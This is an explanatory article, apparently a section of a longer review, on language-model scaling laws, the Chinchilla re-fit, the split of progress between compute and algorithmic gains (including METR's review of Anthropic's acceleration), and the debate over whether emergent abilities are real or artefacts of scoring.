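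There were two causes. The main text rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by around 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, a setting in the fitting software made it stop before it had found the best values, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The example above uses the unrounded constants, so only the second error affects it. The re-fitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2,085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

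| | Published constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Fall in loss | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Share of the removable error that disappears | 30% | 34% |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters | about 70 | about 20 |

The re-fit strengthens the advice to increase parameters and data equally, but it shifts the estimated floor on loss by more than the loss falls when compute increases tenfold. Other researchers had already used the faulty constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web page about the re-fit, lists examples including an estimate of the carbon emissions from training and a popular blog post warning that text might run out.

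### Why the error follows a power law

According to the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the leading explanation is that the power law comes largely from the data. Suppose text contains patterns of very unequal importance, and failing to learn the k-th most important one adds error in proportion to 1/k<sup>1.34</sup>. A model with room for n patterns learns the n most important, and the combined error from the rest shrinks roughly as 1/n<sup>0.34</sup>. Doubling n then removes 21% of the remaining error, however large the model already is. Early gains come from common words and grammar, and later ones from an ever longer list of rare facts and constructions.

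This is still a hypothesis. Theorists have had more success with simpler measures of error, such as the average squared difference between prediction and truth. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law in next-token loss as unclear.

If the data alone set the exponents, changing the network's design would not change them. Consistent with this, Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements made to transformers since 2017 lowered the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. All these models had under 30 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the gap is at today's sizes.

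The exponents also depend on how developers prepare the data and on how much the network's internal representations change during training. Lavie and colleagues add that even the form of the equation may partly be an artefact of how researchers fit it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. A scaling law therefore describes a pattern in the results of a particular training recipe on a particular body of text, and it is not guaranteed to hold far outside the tested range.

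### The scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues from the same curves that scaling is a very inefficient method. Kaplan's exponent for compute is one twentieth, so halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million times as much. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required rose as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Users could plainly see the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but each step took about 70 times as much compute, and Ord observes that one would hope for a noticeable improvement from such a large increase in resources.

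Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already achieved one such halving. A second would take another million-fold increase, and a third is probably out of reach. At fivefold growth a year, a million-fold increase takes about eight and a half years.

Test scores can show the same pattern. In an older projection, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. Actual records had already passed those figures because people had found better ways to use existing models, so the projection was fair as a warning about scaling alone but poor as a forecast of AI's overall progress.

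Ord's arithmetic is correct for Kaplan's formula, but that formula has no floor on the loss. Kaplan's team knew that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero. In Hoffmann's version, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.92, because 0.96 is far below the floor. If the floor consists of randomness that no predictor could remove, it makes more sense to count only the error above it. Halving that error takes roughly 50 to 100 times the compute, depending on the constants, or two and a half to three years of fivefold annual growth. Ord considers the Chinchilla curve even more discouraging than Kaplan's because it flattens faster than a pure power law, but a floor would produce the same bend. Returns still diminish steeply, but much less steeply than a million-fold increase in compute per halving implies.

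Ord also argues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, without changing how steeply the compute requirement rises as results improve. The move from LSTMs to transformers seems to have been an exception, at least in small models. Ord thinks a more efficient way of learning may exist, since people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. Anyone who found it could run it in data centres built for today's less efficient methods.

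In the essay, Ord accepts that progress has been impressive, but says this was possible because companies started out spending so little that they could multiply their budgets thousands of times and still expect the results to be worth the money. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he takes no position on whether the pretraining laws will continue to hold, but expects scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020.

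### How close is the floor?

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. That uncertainty is very small after "the capital of France is" and large after "my neighbour's name is". Nobody knows its true value for language as a whole, but *Know Your Limits* (2025) presents a way to estimate it token by token. In its experiments, models trained to approach these estimates did better on new text than models trained to a still lower loss, presumably because the latter overfit. The fitted E could also include loss from patterns that today's transformers fail to learn, in which case a different design could go below it.

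The uncertainty matters more as models grow. A pretraining run with 850 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly as before, would use about as much compute as Grok 4's entire training. The published constants predict a loss of 1.78 for this run, about 0.08 above their floor. The re-fitted constants predict 1.86, only 0.05 above their floor, and under them a loss of 1.78 is unattainable. The two floors are further apart than either prediction is from its own floor, so the curve cannot show whether the largest models have nearly exhausted what there is to learn from text.

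Even a very small gap in loss could correspond to a large difference in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Many tokens are easy for any decent model, and many others are impossible for anyone to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on real reasoning, such as the result of a long calculation, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 2% to 50%. The average loss then falls by only 0.003, a twentieth of the reduction from ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example.

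Small differences in loss also add up over a passage. The larger model in the worked example gives 100 tokens of typical text more than 800 times the probability that Chinchilla does. Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives some real evidence that small differences matter. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher, only 0.05 above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam questions.

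The same reasoning can support pessimism. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but argued that the most important abilities might appear only when loss is very close to its minimum. Getting there could take 100 more tenfold increases in compute rather than one. The scaling law predicts how much compute is needed to reach a given loss, but not which abilities a model will have at that loss.

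In the same draft, nost predicted that making models larger would achieve little and leave them weak at abstract reasoning. That prediction has not held up, as the Olympiad and Navier–Stokes results show. But the systems behind those results relied heavily on reinforcement learning and inference compute, so the results do not settle how much ability comes from lower pretraining loss alone.

### Intelligence as a logarithm, and what it is worth

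Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts the diminishing returns but sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. In *Three Observations* (2025), he says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Ten times the resources would then add one step, and a hundred times would add two. He justifies the investment by saying that the social and economic value of each equal step grows at a "super-exponential" rate.

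The first claim depends on how intelligence is measured. If it is measured by the fall in loss, each tenfold increase in inputs adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed the distance from the starting loss to the floor. If each halving of the loss above the floor counts as an equal step, intelligence grows with the logarithm of the inputs. That convention is reasonable, but the scaling laws don't require it or show that intelligence is a single quantity.

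Most of the economic case rests on the claim about value. If each step costs ten times as much as the last but only doubles the model's value, returns fall further behind spending each time. To keep up, each step has to multiply the value by at least ten. Growth faster than any exponential would eventually achieve that, though investors might run out of money or patience first. Altman estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so a step that is too expensive today may pay for itself later.

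Altman offers no measurements of value. OpenAI has since published charts in which its computing power and revenue both roughly triple each year. Ord believes the figures but doubts that the extra compute caused a proportional rise in revenue. Loss falls only as the 0.05th power of compute, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if revenue rose almost exactly in line with compute. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford.

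In the same discussion, Ben West points out that if a model's work is worth what a person would charge by the hour, doubling the length of the tasks it can do only doubles its value, which would justify at most doubling the compute. West finds this too simple, partly because some results are worth little until they are complete. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a single $100,000 query that solves an open research problem where a $100 query fails, but leaves open how common such cases are. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can now produce results of this kind. In much ordinary work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, a slightly better answer is probably worth only slightly more, so Ord's diminishing returns are likely to show up in revenue there as well.

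## How much of the progress comes from scale, and how much from better methods?

A scaling law describes one training recipe applied at different sizes, but developers keep changing the recipe. They filter training text in new ways, redesign parts of the network and add training stages, so the models of 2026 differ from those of 2020 in method as well as size. A slowdown in compute growth would end most of the progress if size produced most of the improvement, but progress could continue on much smaller training runs if better methods produced it.

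### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the resulting gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the compute an older one did, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of effective compute relative to the older one.

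Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year, 225-fold in two and 3,375-fold in three. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each factor's share can be calculated. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 3 is 1.10, so compute accounts for 59% of this growth and efficiency for 41%.

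This arithmetic assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that an old method with compute C performs as well as a new one with C divided by f(C). If f is always 3, this arithmetic holds. If f is 3 for a small model and 30 for a large one, some of the gain that seems to come from better methods is a result of having more compute.

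### Estimates from past models

An earlier study led by Anson Ho estimated from published language models that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Raw compute grew roughly ten-million-fold over the same period, so methods account for a little under 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that the true efficiency gain may be about ten times smaller, because the models with the most compute also tend to use the best methods, and the two effects are easily mixed up in a statistical fit. That would lower the gain to about 2 times a year.

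Both versions measure progress by loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by ability instead. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, in two years a model could match today's best with a thirty-sixth of the training compute.

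Researchers call this a "catch-up" estimate because it measures how little compute later developers need to reproduce an ability that someone has already reached. One reason to expect such estimates to be high is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, whose own compute is not counted in the weaker model's total. Another is that followers already know which methods worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely.

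Another reason is that many of the newer models on Ho's scale reason at length before answering. This uses inference compute, which a comparison of training compute leaves out, so some of the apparent reduction in compute is a shift from training to inference. Developers may also aim their training at the kinds of task that appear in tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding test than their overall ability predicted, and lower on a test involving images, which suggests some specialisation.

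The sixfold figure is still useful for estimating how soon an existing ability will become cheap, because copying from other developers also lowers the cost. It says less about how fast the leading developer can advance with nobody to copy.

### Gains that grow with scale

To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach's team trained small transformers with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute they needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had less than a twofold effect. Their effects also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. The team estimated from other research that inventions it had not tested would multiply the gain by less than ten. That put the total for small models below 100-fold.

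Most of the remaining gain seems to come from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from replacing Kaplan's advice on balancing parameters and data with Hoffmann's. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the first change gives a 352-fold gain and the second a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, together they make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total that the team could account for.

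Developers adopted the transformer only once, but it brought further gains as their budgets grew. The same analysis puts its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold with 2017 levels of compute. A laboratory that had kept its 2017 budget would have seen far slower algorithmic progress than the headline rate. Measured progress also depends on the baseline, since models seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM but show much less improvement when compared with an early transformer.

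The team extrapolated the 352-fold figure from very small models, so it could be far from the true value. Over a millionfold increase in compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent would double or halve the figure. If the transformer's advantage does keep growing at larger sizes, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in efficiency, and how much progress to attribute to each becomes partly arbitrary.

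### Better data or better models?

"Better methods" can mean a better network or better text to train it on. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model.

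The earliest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest drew on the wider web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would most improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because each model had learned from different text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. They repeated runs to reduce noise.

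Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects hardly depended on each other, since adding the effect of the model recipe to that of the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two reductions gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the catch-up estimate.

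Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. When developers enlarge a network or spread its training over more chips, parameter updates can become unstable and memory can run out. Much research on models solves these problems. An experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP shows little benefit from this work because runs of that size seldom have these problems, but a run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might fail without it.

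The figure for data may also be too high for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so removing worthless pages helps it. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering leaves so little that it has to train on the same text dozens of times. The figure probably also depends on the choice of test. Gundlach and colleagues, who measured progress by loss, cite estimates that better data selection gives at most a threefold gain. Filters that favour informative pages may raise scores on factual questions more than they improve prediction of ordinary text.

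The estimates imply quite different divisions of credit, and the division also depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency's share if compute grows fivefold a year | Its share if compute only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 28% | 48% |
| Ho's earlier study, 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold | 36% | 57% |
| Genewein and colleagues, recent trend | 3-fold | 41% | 61% |
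| Ho and colleagues, equal ability | 6-fold | 53% | 72% |

If compute has grown at the rate Epoch AI reports for the largest models, it accounts for about half of the progress or more. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, gives a rough guess that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of the total. Even the highest estimate in the table reaches that range only if the compute behind leading models has grown less than fivefold a year.

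### Progress while pretraining stood still

OpenAI's records suggest that for a time pretraining contributed very little. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models on a private set of text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. (Loss depends on the test text, so these figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.92.)

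Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Progress across the industry sped up during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also linked it to reasoning models.

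OpenAI tried a larger model in this period, GPT-4.5, and many users found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute. Staying on the earlier trend would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The pause therefore reflected both a shortage of chips and a better use for them. It has since ended, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed fall in loss to GPT-5.3.

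Pachocki interprets the same history differently. He says most methods draw out abilities that a model already has from learning to predict text on a very large computer. GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively before OpenAI trained models specifically to reason, which encouraged the company to build reasoning models. On this view, post-training from 2023 to 2025 was using up potential that earlier scaling had created.

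That is plausible for the first reasoning models, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. But better data and designs also lower the loss, so a lower loss alone does not show a gain from scale. The curve is also uncertain. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, the company changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

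### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic attributes more of the progress to better methods than OpenAI does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in ability. He also disclosed there that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

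Grok 4 had used about five times that limit a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another leader of the 2020 study, says that some of the Claude models under the limit still advanced the state of the art, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Kaplan adds that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability.

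The company was about to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for efficiency attracts investors. However, McCandlish also said that Anthropic wants regulators to lower the threshold for covering a large developer's models to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would subject more of Anthropic's own models to regulation. The figures come from people with direct access to the records, so they are better evidence about Claude than outside estimates.

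But they describe individual training runs, and companies also use compute for many other things. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $500 million, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that find better methods. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

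### How much faster is Anthropic improving?

Better methods may also be arriving faster, because AI now helps to find them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff saw data on training, compute and unreleased models and conducted about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

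The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest internal models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but compute may still have contributed as much to each year's progress as before. METR credits most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a very uncertain estimate of around 80%. The AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than working alone.

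Employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. Users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

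Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that McCandlish acknowledged this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. METR says its estimate might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation of research could instead make the estimate too low.

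Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is research labour, including work done by AI, and compute is research compute. Doubling labour alone speeds progress up by a factor of 1.46, because the additional ideas can't be tested until chips are available. Doubling both speeds it up by a factor of 2.

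When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The exact share depends on how causes are assigned. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still an indirect cause of the progress those chips made possible. But the objection means that METR's finding on training compute is compatible with a large contribution from compute used in experiments.

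### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

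Both findings may be right. The companies use different indexes, and Anthropic may have changed how it does research sooner or more thoroughly. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would also be hard to distinguish from steady growth over a single year. METR's account has the advantage of coming from outsiders, while Google DeepMind was reporting on itself. Google DeepMind's position has also shifted. In an interview covered by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

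A doubling at Anthropic is therefore the more likely reading of the evidence, but that evidence covers only one company over one year and does not establish that AI assistance has sped up the whole industry.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built human knowledge of a field into their programs, which helped at first, but simpler, more general methods later overtook these programs by using more computation.

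The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs that learned by playing against themselves later beat champions at Go. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning likewise displaced hand-written rules about sounds and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should favour search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

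Sutton argues that the ideas that last are those that benefit from more computation. His argument is often read as a claim that size matters and ideas do not, which later evidence contradicts. The transformer fits his actual claim well, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also fits, since it turns more computation into more practice. Data selection fits less neatly, because choosing good text by hand adds human judgement, but developers increasingly leave the choice to trained programs, as Sutton would have predicted.

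Defenders of scale can also reply that better methods require large amounts of compute, both to discover them and to benefit from them. Work by Gundlach and colleagues strongly supports the second claim, but the first is only partly true. Some ideas need large experiments because problems of stability and memory appear only in large models, but the Olmo team chose its data mixture by training many tiny models. Patel and Han report a suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find improvements in data by trial and error. If so, AI assistance could speed up data improvements, which have been the largest source of gains in small models.

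The claim that exponentially growing inputs are producing general intelligence therefore holds up better if it is restated to cover all the compute that developers use, not just ever larger training runs. Applied to training runs alone, it fits the years up to GPT-4 much better than the years since, when models advanced without a matching increase in the size of each run. Developers also use compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Those uses have kept growing, and much of the algorithmic progress depended on them.

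This will matter when compute growth slows, as it probably will within a few years. Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year. If efficiency still triples, effective compute will grow sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. If efficiency gains depend on compute and fall to 1.5-fold, effective compute will grow only threefold. McCandlish expects AI systems to counteract the slowdown by doing more of the research, and thinks progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

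## Does scale produce a different kind of system, or only a better one?

McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of AI research, something very little earlier software could do. People who call large models a different kind of problem often point to this, but they may also mean that developers do not know what a model can do until they have trained it, or that a single model serves many uses nobody designed. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Most of the research concerns whether anyone can predict a model's abilities.

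### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The idea that growth in quantity can bring a change in kind comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but denied that a scientist could work out everything else from those laws. He wrote that psychology is not applied biology. His main example was broken symmetry, in which many particles together settle into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern them, as when the atoms in a magnet line up in one direction.

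Fifty years later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), described a similar gap in language models, whose loss falls predictably as they grow even though particular abilities can appear abruptly. Both can happen because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, much as a season's average weather is easier to predict than a given day's.

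Arithmetic is a clear example of an ability that can improve sharply with scale. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25%. Versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model scored 60%. Developers therefore pay for a bigger model without knowing what it will be better at, or whether its new abilities will include harmful ones.

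Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One case was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the training compute.

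Size was not the only factor, however. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, had not, although both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. Better training methods can therefore change the size at which an ability appears.

### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model earns credit only when every digit is right, scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though accuracy on single digits improves steadily.

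If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing the task is p<sup>10</sup>.

| Success rate at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The number of correct steps rises steadily from model to model, but the first three models almost always fail to complete the task, and only after that does the completion rate climb rapidly. On a test with 100 such tasks, the first model would probably score zero, and quite possibly the second would too, so the test wouldn't show even the slow early improvement.

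Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They found the familiar jump in performance when they counted only fully correct answers, but smooth improvement with model size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance at getting the whole answer right.

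They then examined published results from BIG-bench. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent. Multiple choice has a threshold too. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 34% while a wrong option stays at 35%, it still scores zero, but two more percentage points would give it full marks. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. They also made the scores of steadily improving image-recognition networks jump by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

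These experiments refute the common inference that a jump in a model's score means a jump in the model itself. They don't show that real jumps never happen, and the paper says so explicitly. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six tasks was improving while the scores stayed near chance, but they thought this was at best part of the explanation for the jumps.

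The objection also leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. An all-or-nothing score is the right one for many uses. A bank, for example, can't use a payment that is only 90% correct. And a smooth curve helps forecasters only if they have chosen the right measure beforehand and know how many steps the task has, which they can't do for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

The underlying change can also be fast. If we treat the answer to a three-digit sum as three independent digits, the GPT-3 scores imply that accuracy per digit rose from under 22% to 43% and then to 93%. That is less abrupt than the rise from 1% to 80% in accuracy on whole answers, but still large for a thirtyfold increase in model size.

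### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in a model's loss instead of its size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, which covered skills such as reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

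The team then rescored the exam questions by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, a measure with no threshold. That probability stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score began to fall earlier, which favours Schaeffer's explanation, but a model can lower its Brier score merely by becoming less confident in wrong answers. Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than jumping, but anyone extrapolating from models with a higher loss would have predicted no progress.

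Luck can also produce an apparent jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting values. When the models were tested on adding numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. A chart with one model at each size could therefore show a jump only because a lucky run followed an unlucky one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can create a false threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump remains when the questions, prompts and scoring are changed.

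A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. Ganguli's claim does not depend on the answer, because researchers have so far mostly had to train the models to find out where an ability begins, whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

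### What OpenAI noticed as the loss fell

Jakub Pachocki's loss series, published in November 2026, extends this history to much larger models. The table's third column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
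| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | research mathematics |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more of them once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about one half, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, who wrote more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

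Pachocki concedes that developers' figures are hard to compare, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it doesn't capture gains from long reasoning. He also doesn't know how low loss can go. He expects it to fall more slowly as it nears that limit, with each small improvement bringing a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a flattening curve would then count as a sign of bigger leaps to come.

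The comparison problem is at least partly solvable. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test text, which is OpenAI's internal code. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shape of the curve is less certain. Toby Ord suspects it is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Mowshowitz is also concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. This could hide some progress in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the curve is flat.

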